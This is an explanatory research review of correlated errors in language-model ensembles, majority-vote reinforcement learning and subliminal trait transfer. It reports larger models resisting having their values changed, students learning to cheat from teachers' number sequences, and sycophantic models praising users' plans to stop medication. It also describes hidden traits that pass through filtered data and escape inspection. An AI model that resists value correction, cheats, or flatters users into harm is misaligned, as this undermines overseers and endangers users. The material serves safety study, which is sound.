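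Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers without an answer key. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes were more similar to the judge's received higher marks, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a loop, such a judge could let the members' shared mistakes through.

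The same researchers trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The stronger model improved more when the two had made different mistakes before this training. So if the models in a loop become more alike, they may gain less both from voting and from training on each other's labels.

### Possible causes and misleading measurements

The obvious explanation for shared mistakes is that models learn from much of the same internet text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) also suggests similar architectures and similar fine-tuning on human feedback, but does not separate the effects of these causes. Kim and colleagues found more agreement between models with the same architecture. Goel and colleagues found that a different type of architecture might not make errors much more diverse, and that capability and similarity were more strongly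 linked in models trained to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues trained three open-weight models with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, and the error correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.15. GRPO alone therefore does not explain the overlap among frontier models.

Models can also fail together because a question is hard, even if they share no flaw. In Kohli's simulation, though, differences in question difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the actual vote and an independent vote. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

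Faulty test questions are a more serious problem. Of the ten hardest questions on Colombian law, two required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Wrong answers to these five are weak evidence that the models have learned something false.

Wrong answer keys inflate the measured error correlation most when the models are very accurate. Suppose judges err independently on 4% of two-option questions, and the key is independently wrong on 4%. Each judge would appear to be 92% accurate, and any two would appear to have an error correlation of 0.46, although their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected their estimate, but they tested this on the weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide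 the effect. Part of the 0.56 correlation among GPT, Claude and Grok could therefore come from wrong labels.

Spiro's forecasting study shows how the choice of measure can create a correlation. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no events, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference. But the error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0 and is the same for every model. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently chose random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors with a correlation of 0.86.

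All three models in that study overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of about 11 points. Human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's release followed a similar pattern across five subject areas. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited the bias from human writing, but five areas are too few to establish that.

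### Debate when most models start out wrong

Theories differ on whether letting models debate before they vote should help. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that expected accuracy stays the same from round to round if agents update their beliefs by counting the answers they see. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theory in which debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions.

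*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared debates between three copies of a model with copies that reconsidered their answers alone for as many rounds, and repeated this for three different models. Three rounds of debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point for two of the models, with no clear gain for the third. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer on 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more of the questions than they did without communication. When the copies began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83% of the time. After 12 rounds on questions where the copies had first disagreed, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent votes, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies working alone.

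Debate therefore leads models to share errors even before they are retrained. A loop that trains on debated answers would then teach those errors to every model in the ensemble.

The starting majority mattered even more in Hu's experiments in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, groups that started mostly right reached a correct consensus in 71–100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0–32% for groups that started mostly wrong. The dividing line was a starting share of roughly 36–39% correct, much like the unstable fixed point in Smith's populations.

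Increasing the group from 6 to 24 agents made no difference, and mixed groups scored below their best member. A correct minority lost at least 71% of the time, though this figure is based on few questions. Hu argues that agents cannot filter out harmful changes of mind because they would need to know which of their original answers were right. The agents saw only vote counts and sometimes confidence levels, so these results concern majority pressure, not persuasion by argument.

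A wrong majority can be easier to correct when its error comes from information the other agents haven't seen. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave false information to only some agents. Debate never did significantly better than voting when one agent was misinformed, but it did better when most were. The remaining agents had not seen the false information and could contribute something different. When a misconception is common among models, every agent may hold it, leaving none to correct the others.

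### Overlap in values

Most of these measurements concern factual errors, but *Utility Engineering* (2025) studied values by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and estimating how much they valued each one. More capable models had more similar preferences, even across model families, and most models had similar views on 150 US policy proposals. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, which could be a shared misalignment if it affected their behaviour. But larger models generally disliked coercive power more, so some of what they share is desirable.

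Other comparisons found both shared leanings and differences. Most of the 44 models in *Value Portrait* (2025) prioritised benevolence, security and self-direction. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that 21 models mostly favoured secular and self-expressive values, while people within each of five countries varied widely. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), priorities tended to be similar among models from the same company but differed between companies. That comparison used scenarios on which models disagreed strongly, so it probably overstates how much they differ in general. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), models' preferences between countries changed with the deployment setting, so a single ranking may not describe a model's values well.

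None of these studies measures how often models share a wrong value. In the closest test, Hossain and colleagues' safety test, the three frontier models departed from the reference preferences in about 29% of cases, with a correlation of 0.60. These departures were mistakes only if the reference preferences were right.

A group can also settle on a position that its members would not choose on their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told copies of a model what the rest of the group thought and asked them to choose between two opinions, A and B. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing A generally followed

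**P(A) = ½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)])**

where *m* is the share of the group holding A minus the share holding B, *h* is the model's own bias towards A, and β is its tendency to follow the majority. Suppose β is 1.5 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly split group, a member chooses A 57% of the time, and a large group then moves to about 95% for A. If nearly everyone starts with B, however, the group stays there, with only 12% choosing A.

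De Marzo and colleagues estimated that such lasting reversals were possible for about 60% of opinion pairs with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. The models in that study were not trained on the group's opinions. A distillation loop that did train models on them could turn a position sustained by conformity into one that each model tends to give when asked alone.

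## Reinforcement learning from majority votes

Training on the most common answer requires no answer key, and many models improve quickly this way. But it reinforces the majority answer whether or not that answer is correct, so it can also make a common mistake permanent. Most of the experiments use votes among a single model's own answers, so conclusions about groups of different models are partly inference.

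Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the standard method, test-time reinforcement learning. It trains a model on the questions of a test without showing it the answers. Each step has four parts:

1. The model writes 64 responses to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although only the model produced it.
3. A program keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
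4. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, makes the rewarded responses more likely and the others less likely.

The updated model then votes again, so the pseudo-labels change as it learns. The 64 responses play the part of an ensemble.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, it improved almost as much as a copy trained on the true answers. On AMC, another competition, a smaller model scored over 20 percentage points higher after training than its own majority vote had before training, so the method does more than teach a model its original consensus. Zuo and colleagues think that better answers lead to better votes, which lead to better answers.

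The gains were smaller on harder problems. When the researchers trained the smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest.

### Correct rewards from a wrong label

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. A wrong answer correctly gets a reward of 0 whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were common because the model's mistakes were scattered. On average, its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its responses.

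A response gets the wrong reward only if the pseudo-label is wrong and the response either matches that label or is correct. The 8% of rewards that were wrong therefore all came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, where about 13% of rewards were wrong.

This makes the training signal look better than it is. Suppose 5 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 2 are correct and the other 25 each give a different wrong answer. Then 25 of the 32 rewards (78%) are correct, but every rewarded response is wrong and both correct responses go unrewarded. Lucky hits also become rarer as the model grows more consistent. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 responses share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and 4 give other wrong answers, so only those 4 get the correct reward.

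Rewarding wrong answers does more harm than failing to reward right ones. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on arithmetic with majority votes and used the true answers to correct some of the rewards. The model's final accuracy was 57.6% with no corrections, 66.6% when they corrected a tenth of the rewards for wrong answers, and 96.0% when they corrected all of them. When they restored every missing reward for right answers but still rewarded the wrong ones, accuracy was 74.8%.

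### A vote between two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one with probability *p*. Three votes produce a correct majority if all three are correct, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If the student copies the result of the vote, its new probability of answering correctly is the sum of the two:

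***p*(next) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³**

The fixed points at 0 and 1 are attracting. The third, at 0.5, is unstable because each round multiplies a small distance from it by 1.5.

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy can rise while some errors become fixed. Suppose a model takes a ten-question test and starts with a 60% chance of answering each of six questions correctly and a 40% chance on each of the other four. Its average accuracy rises from 52% to 58% in four rounds and ends at 60%. The steady rise hides the fact that the model is becoming more likely to get those four questions wrong, until it gets them wrong every time.

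Collecting more votes doesn't move the dividing line. With 63 votes instead of three, the probability of a correct answer would fall from 0.40 to about 0.05 in a single round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that when there are two possible answers, more votes make it more certain that the pseudo-label is the answer the model favours, even if that answer is wrong. The model's responses generally don't show whether the favoured answer is correct, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident correct one.

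The calculation assumes that the student copies the vote fully in each round. Real training moves in smaller steps, so the student takes longer to reach the same end point. If it moved only a tenth of the way toward the vote each round, a small distance from 0.5 would grow by 5% per round instead of 50%.

It also assumes that the votes are independent, which is reasonable for repeated samples from one model because *p* already includes any error they share. The assumption that questions don't affect each other is less plausible. If it held, long-run accuracy could never exceed the share of questions on which the correct answer starts ahead. The AMC model did exceed the score of its original vote, so training on some questions probably helped it with others.

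### More than two answers

With several possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. Suppose there are again three votes, and a random draw decides when all three differ. An answer with share *p* then has a new share of

***p*(next) = *p*(1 + *p* − *S*)**

where *S* is the sum of the squared shares of all the answers, or the chance that two random responses agree. With two answers, this reduces to the earlier formula.

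If the correct answer has a share of 0.40 and two wrong answers have 0.30 each, the correct one rises to 0.57 in four rounds. If a single wrong answer has the remaining 0.60, the correct one falls to 0.10. Whether the correct answer survives therefore depends on how concentrated the mistakes are as well as how many there are. This matters because different language models often choose the same wrong option.

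The formula also shows that an answer gains whenever its share is larger than *S*, even if it isn't the most common. Suppose the correct answer starts at 25%, one wrong answer at 30%, and 45 other wrong answers at 1% each:

| Round | Correct answer | Leading wrong answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| 2 | 29% | 39% | 31% |
| 4 | 31% | 52% | 17% |
| 6 | 25% | 69% | 6% |
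| 8 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% |

For four rounds, accuracy improves because the vote eliminates scattered mistakes. Once most of these are gone, the leading wrong answer overtakes the correct one. Early improvement on a question is therefore weak evidence that the loop will end with the correct answer.

### Collapse onto wrong answers

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the AIME 2025 problems and found that its responses increasingly agreed on wrong answers. The share of responses giving the most common answer rose to almost 100%, while the pseudo-labels were nearly always wrong. Accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero, so the model lost little knowledge.

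The same model started with higher accuracy on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, but majority-vote training cut it from 39.5% to 10.9%. Across five models and six tests, the standard method raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. All seven failures involved models with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

Majority votes are wrong more often on harder tests. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) report in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME 2024. Wu, Tan and colleagues likewise found in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority.

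Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked accuracy on individual problems. Across three models and two tests, the models reliably solved 44.5% of problems from start to finish. Another 21.6% were solvable at first but lost accuracy, and the models newly learned to solve only 0.7%. Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems. The stronger Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%, because it already solved about three-quarters of the problems reliably.

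The "extinction window" is the early period in which the correct answer can still win the vote. Lin and colleagues found that, on the MATH-500 problems that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none by the last third of training. Before the collapse, the majority answer often changed from one step to the next. These changes stopped before accuracy visibly dropped, so their rate can serve as a warning that requires no answer key.

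Wang and colleagues found much smaller losses with the same Llama model and test, using their own training set-up. The trained model still solved about 90% of the problems that its original majority vote had solved. The two studies count losses differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but large losses may not be inevitable.

Problems that got worse rarely recovered in Lin and colleagues' experiments. Under the voting formula, such errors might also become harder to correct from outside. The rewards give GRPO no training signal when every response to a question earns the same one. When the probability of a correct answer has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10, a batch of 32 responses still has a 97% chance of containing at least one. Two rounds later the probability is 0.002, and the chance is 7%. Even with a perfect answer key, there would then seldom be a correct response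 to reward. The error would be entrenched in the sense of being harder to remove, though none of these experiments tested whether true labels could reverse a collapse.

### Remedies and the information they add

The remedies differ in how much they rely on the model's own answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most later versions of the method still depend on how often an answer appears. The following results come from different models and tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

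| Remedy | Model and test | Majority vote | With remedy | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% | – |
| Trained reward corrector | Qwen3-1.7B, AMC 2023 | 55.4% | 60.0% | 64.7% |
| Two-model ensemble | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six mathematics tests | 33.0% | 37.5% | 38.9% |
| Four-model ensemble | Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic | 57.4% | 71.5% | 93.2% |
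| Monitoring changes in the vote | Qwen2.5-7B, four mathematics tests | 42.3% | 45.5% | – |

In Liao and colleagues' method, a second model turns each solution into a short program, and a computer runs it. If the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as five votes instead of one. In Shen and colleagues' example with 18 wrong and 10 correct responses, the correct answer would win if the check passed at least three more correct responses than wrong ones.

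Running the program adds outside information in the form of reliable calculation, but a model still writes the program and may misread the question just as the solver did. In tests, the checker's verdicts were right only about 73% of the time, and treating them as final worked less well than giving them extra votes. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 16.7% when it wrote its own checks and 20.8% when a separate coding model wrote them. For two other models, self-checking worked almost as well as using a separate model.

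The largest effect was on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%.

Shen and colleagues trained a reward corrector to judge solutions to problems with known answers, with extra emphasis on cases where the most common answer was wrong or a less common one was correct. They then froze it and used it on new problems. The corrector checks the most common answer and, if it rejects that one, the second most common. If it accepts neither, no response gets a reward. On the same 92,160 responses, the corrector gave 73.1% fewer undeserved rewards than majority voting, though it withheld more rewards that were deserved.

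It improved accuracy in all nine combinations of models and tests. The AMC result in the table is an average of three training runs. For that result, the corrector learned from 528 solutions to only 20 labelled questions. The corrector was larger than the model it corrected, so some of the benefit may have come from its prior knowledge.

Another experiment isolates the effect of the labels. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on AIME 2024 by majority vote scored 20.2%. It scored 19.0% with an untrained corrector of the same size and 21.5% with a trained one. These differences are small for a test of 30 problems, but the untrained corrector showed no sign of helping. The labels are used only to train the corrector before the loop starts, and freezing the corrector keeps the loop from changing it. The corrector might still miss a new kind of mistake that appears later.

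**An ensemble that uses disagreement.** The method closest to an ensemble distillation loop is RLER, which Tan and colleagues developed. In its main version, two copies of a model each write eight responses to every question and vote together. Each copy then trains on different questions, using responses from both. The reward is a blend:

reward = (1 − α) × (the answer's share of responses) + α × (1 if it is the majority answer, otherwise 0)

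The weight α increases with the copies' confidence in the majority answer. When they are less confident, the method also trains on fewer of the responses that give that answer. At the end, the researchers merge the copies into one model.

This weakens the effect of a wrong majority on the rewards but doesn't reverse it. With α at 0.5, the wrong answer in the example of 18 and 10 responses would receive a reward of 0.78 and the correct one 0.16. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, choosing responses this way reduced the average error in the rewards from 65.5% to 50.5% when the majority was wrong.

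RLER adds no outside information, and both copies start with the same errors. Training them separately made them differ, and voting together then corrected some of the errors they did not share. Before training, their joint vote was 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the copies were on average. This advantage grew to 4.9 points partway through training, then fell to 2.1 by the end. Using eight copies instead of two, with the same total number of responses, barely changed accuracy.

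On the six mathematics tests, RLER came close to training with true labels. The gap was larger on the arithmetic problems, which the researchers generated themselves to rule out any that the model had seen before. Even four copies finished almost 22 points below training with true labels there. The model's chance of finding a correct answer in 16 attempts also fell from 89.2% before training to 75.8%, while training with true labels raised it to 95.5%.

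**Monitoring changes in the vote.** Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, also uses no labels. It reduces rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates on questions where a disputed answer has become dominant. It cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0% for Llama. It can protect a correct answer that is still competing, but the researchers note that it has little chance to do so when a model's initial accuracy is near zero. Wang and colleagues' label-free method, which makes training more cautious when the vote is close, had a similar limit: it kept Qwen2.5-1.5B at 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro questions, but the model still collapsed on AIME 2025.

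### Groups of different models

Yuan and colleagues' four models, described in the first section, learned from a joint vote, but the collapse experiments here all used one model or copies of one. The voting formula gives some idea of what to expect from a mixed group. Suppose three models choose between two answers and are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Their average is 0.5, but their majority vote is right only 46.8% of the time. Once all three have learned to match the vote, they are below the dividing line of 0.5, and further rounds move them towards zero, so the group loses an answer that its best member usually got right.

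A mixed group can also reach correct answers that one model's own majority vote would miss. If three models have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 of answering correctly, their majority vote is right 53.2% of the time, and the weakest model learns from the other two. Different models may also make more varied mistakes than samples from one model do, which makes it easier for a correct answer to get the most votes. These advantages are greatest in the first rounds, before the models have trained on the same votes. An error that most of the models share from the start is reinforced in every round, and adding another model that makes the same error strengthens the majority.

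The formula would also apply to behaviour if a loop sorted responses into types and rewarded the most common one. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as reinforcing a model's self-consistent predictions, whatever they are. A group that agreed with mistaken users 60% of the time would do so 90% of the time after four rounds with three votes each, whereas averaging would have left the rate at 60%. The remedies that use outside information might not help, because there may be no reference answers for values.

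## Whether traits and values grow when models train on model output

Majority voting can entrench a wrong answer because it rewards the most common answer. Traits such as flattery or cynicism can also spread when models train on model output, even if the text has nothing to do with the trait. A student model can acquire a trait in one round of training. In most experiments, the trait then persists or fades over further rounds. It grows reliably only when each model is trained to prefer the latest model's answers to an older model's, and the next round starts from the newly trained model.

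### How a trait passes through unrelated data

In 2026, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models can pass on traits through data that never mention them. They called this subliminal learning. A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers give a teacher a trait by fine-tuning it or through a system prompt (a standing instruction), such as telling it that it loves owls.
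2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. A filter removes anything that refers to the trait.
4. A student, which is a copy of the same underlying model without the instruction, trains on what remains.
5. The researchers ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

Cloud and colleagues tested whether traits such as animal preferences and misalignment pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its output, which could be numbers, code or step-by-step reasoning. For comparison, a control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

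In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) found that the effect is real but uneven. Each student trained on 10,000 examples. One Qwen2.5-7B student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control student. However, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on data from teachers that favored those animals, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect with any trait. Inspecting the data would have revealed little, since a simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's number sequences from the control sequences scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

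Harmful behaviour can also pass from teacher to student through number sequences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on numbers from a teacher that the researchers had pushed towards cheating. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of game episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for control students.

### Why a common starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher started from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

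A model with a simple weighted sum as its output shows why. Let **x** be the input, and let **Δ** be the change that the trait made to the teacher's weights. The student lacks that change, so its output differs from the teacher's by **Δ·x**. A training step of size η corrects this by adding η(**Δ·x**)**x** to the student's weights. The movement in the direction of the trait is then proportional to

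**η(Δ·x)²**

which is never negative, whatever the input is about.

Suppose Δ is (2, 1) and the input is (1, −1). The student's output is too low by 1, so its weights change by η(1, −1), and the movement along Δ is 2η − η = η. Another student starts with a first weight 3 higher. Its output is too high by 2, so training changes its weights by η(−2, 2). The movement along Δ is −4η + 2η = −2η, so copying the same output moves this student away from the trait.

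In an ensemble whose members all descend from one base model, a trait that one member acquired later can therefore reach the others through text that looks harmless. But if all the members inherited a trait from the base model, teacher and student don't differ on it, so training has no difference to correct. In the simplified model, the trait stays at the same level, which makes it a neutral fixed point.

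Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied how number sequences can carry a preference for owls, which the theorem doesn't explain. They trace most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes as it processes text). They measured how instructing a model to love an animal changed its activations on average. When they added that change to a model without the instruction, its number sequences passed on the preference, and when they removed it from a teacher with the instruction, almost none of the preference was passed on.

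Training gave the student a similar vector, and undoing this shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The explanation also accounts for some failures. For four animals, the vector never changed the model's stated favourite, and the preference did not transfer.

The vectors depend on the model. For example, a vector taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences from Qwen, so training on those sequences would not push OLMo toward that vector.

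Steering vectors explain only part of the effect, though. In *Beyond Owls*, the best vector raised accuracy on a letter-counting task from 27.3% to 48.8%, while the strongest student reached 59.8%. Blank and colleagues also found that the trait passed on only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights, and not when they updated all of a model's weights.

A student may not show a trait even when its training data carry it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that best explained a set of number sequences. For Qwen2.5-7B, the instruction they found named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The method also worked on datasets that had not changed the students' preferences. When the researchers altered how the students trained, such as by updating only the part of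 the network that represents individual tokens, some of these students acquired the preference. Testing the members of a loop after each round could therefore miss a trait that remains in the training data.

### Transfer between different models

Using models from several developers largely prevents traits from passing through number sequences. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that traits can pass between model families through ordinary answers to instructions, possibly because all the models learned similar associations between wording and topics in pretraining. Most ensemble distillation loops train on ordinary answers, so mixing developers protects them less than the number-sequence experiments suggest.

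The trait can also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher a preference for one of 30 colours, animals or cities, then measured how much more likely the student became to give each of the 30 as its answer. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

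Zhao and Zhong tested only one generation and only pairs with the same starting model. If the effect they found recurred in every round of a loop, a rare trait could turn into a more common, related one. A test for the original trait would show it fading, even as the related trait grew stronger.

### Several teachers at once

Training on more kinds of data from the same teacher does not necessarily dilute the teacher's trait. Egan and colleagues had one teacher write datasets for different tasks and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each. When they compared the changes in the copies' weights, the part due to the task varied between datasets, but the part due to the trait was much the same in all of them. Averaging the changes therefore cancels much of what is specific to one task and keeps the trait, just as averaging models cancels errors specific to individual models and keeps shared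 ones.

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, tested several teachers together, though for only one generation. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to end every answer with a joke. They also trained each copy on number sequences that carried a hidden preference, one for pandas and the other for eagles. They then combined the two teachers' next-token probabilities, used those probabilities to generate new answers, and trained a fresh student on the answers.

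They compared rules for combining the probabilities. The minimum rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives a token. The base-relative rule starts from the original model's probability and changes it only if all the teachers moved it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. For a token that expresses some habit, the rules work as follows (before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one):

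| | Base model | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Average | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher acquired the habit | 2% | 10% | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Both teachers acquired it | 2% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both inherited it | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Both inherited it, one lost it | 10% | 2% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 10% |

With the base-relative rule, the student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but its preferences for pandas and eagles were only a combined 0.55 percentage points higher than the original model's. Training one student on both datasets and averaging the teachers' weights each kept more of the animal preferences.

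The joke is the closest thing in this experiment to a shared misalignment, and it survived because both teachers had learned it. Narang and colleagues wanted to keep it, but the rules don't distinguish wanted habits from unwanted ones, so a harmful habit with the same support would have survived too. The last row of the table shows a further risk, which they did not test. If the base model is misaligned and only some of its descendants have lost the fault, the base-relative rule brings it back.

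Another experiment used four teachers, some of them trained on unsafe medical advice. The base-relative rule kept unsafe answers between 2.5% and 5% even when three of the four had learned to give bad advice, because the fourth had not. Under a looser rule that required the support of only three teachers, unsafe answers rose from 1 out of 80 with one badly trained teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three.

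### Seven traits over many rounds

These experiments stop after one generation. The effect of further generations depends partly on how strongly the student shows the trait, since it becomes the next teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared 102 copies of a small model, Pythia-160M, that had learned to prefer dogs. The strength of the teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variance in how the students ranked. If students usually show the trait more weakly than their teachers, we would expect it to fade over successive generations.

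Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, followed traits over many rounds. "Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further. They studied seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, which they introduced through examples of risky financial advice
- hopelessness
- luckiness, or superstitious optimism
- sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement
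- pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia
- misanthropy

To introduce a trait, the researchers fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples that displayed it strongly. This seed model then wrote the training data for the next model, which wrote the data for the one after that. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each generation's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

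That threshold keeps ordinary noise in the scores from counting as growth, but it also excludes some real growth, such as a slow rise over a short run or any rise from a starting score above 85.

The researchers tried three kinds of training: imitating chat answers, imitating free-form documents, and learning from preferences between pairs of answers. They also varied whether each cycle started from the initial model or from the previous cycle's model:

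| Training | Start of each cycle | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | Initial model | Trait persisted or faded; growth was rare |
| Imitating documents | Initial model | Trait grew in 12 of 270 runs |
| Imitating documents | Previous model | No significant growth |
| Preferences | Initial model | Mostly no growth |
| Preferences | Previous model | Growth in many settings, though very little for misalignment |

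**Imitation.** The document experiments covered bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Traits grew in 12 runs, five with bliss, five with pessimism about Nvidia and two with misalignment. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew most clearly when each generation trained on only 30 documents. With 50 documents, these traits persisted or faded.

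The chat experiments were just as sensitive to small changes. Luckiness grew in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that started with 24 seed examples, when each later generation trained on 30 or 40 answers. With 26 seed examples, the luckiness score fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle.

More data made traits last longer but did not make them grow. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough seed examples it lasted at least 20 cycles. Lasting that long requires very faithful copying, because if each cycle kept 97% of a trait, only 54% would be left after 20 cycles.

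Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds to repeat some of the chat runs in which a trait had grown. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 repeats when they kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they retrained the seed model as well.

The second figure probably overstates how fragile growth is. In the hopelessness experiments, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from about 5 to about 40, so many of the retrained seed models may never have acquired a trait to amplify. Even with the original seed model, results varied widely by trait. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 repeats of the standard procedure, while luckiness grew in none of 20.

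Models usually wrote less coherently as a trait grew. One model that became extremely "lucky" eventually wrote little but strings of emojis, and a misaligned one wrote short, repetitive insults. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural limit on amplification, because developers would notice that such a model had stopped working.

Sycophancy is a worrying exception. In the chat runs where it grew, answers became repetitive and included praise for users' plans, such as stopping their medication, but they stayed fluent, so a check for broken text might not catch the problem.

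### Why continual preference training differs

The preference experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It rewards the model for increasing

**β × (change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change in log-probability of the rejected answer)**

The changes are relative to a reference model, and β controls how close the new model must stay to it. In the main experiment, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Roe and colleagues intended this to represent users who consistently prefer the newest version.

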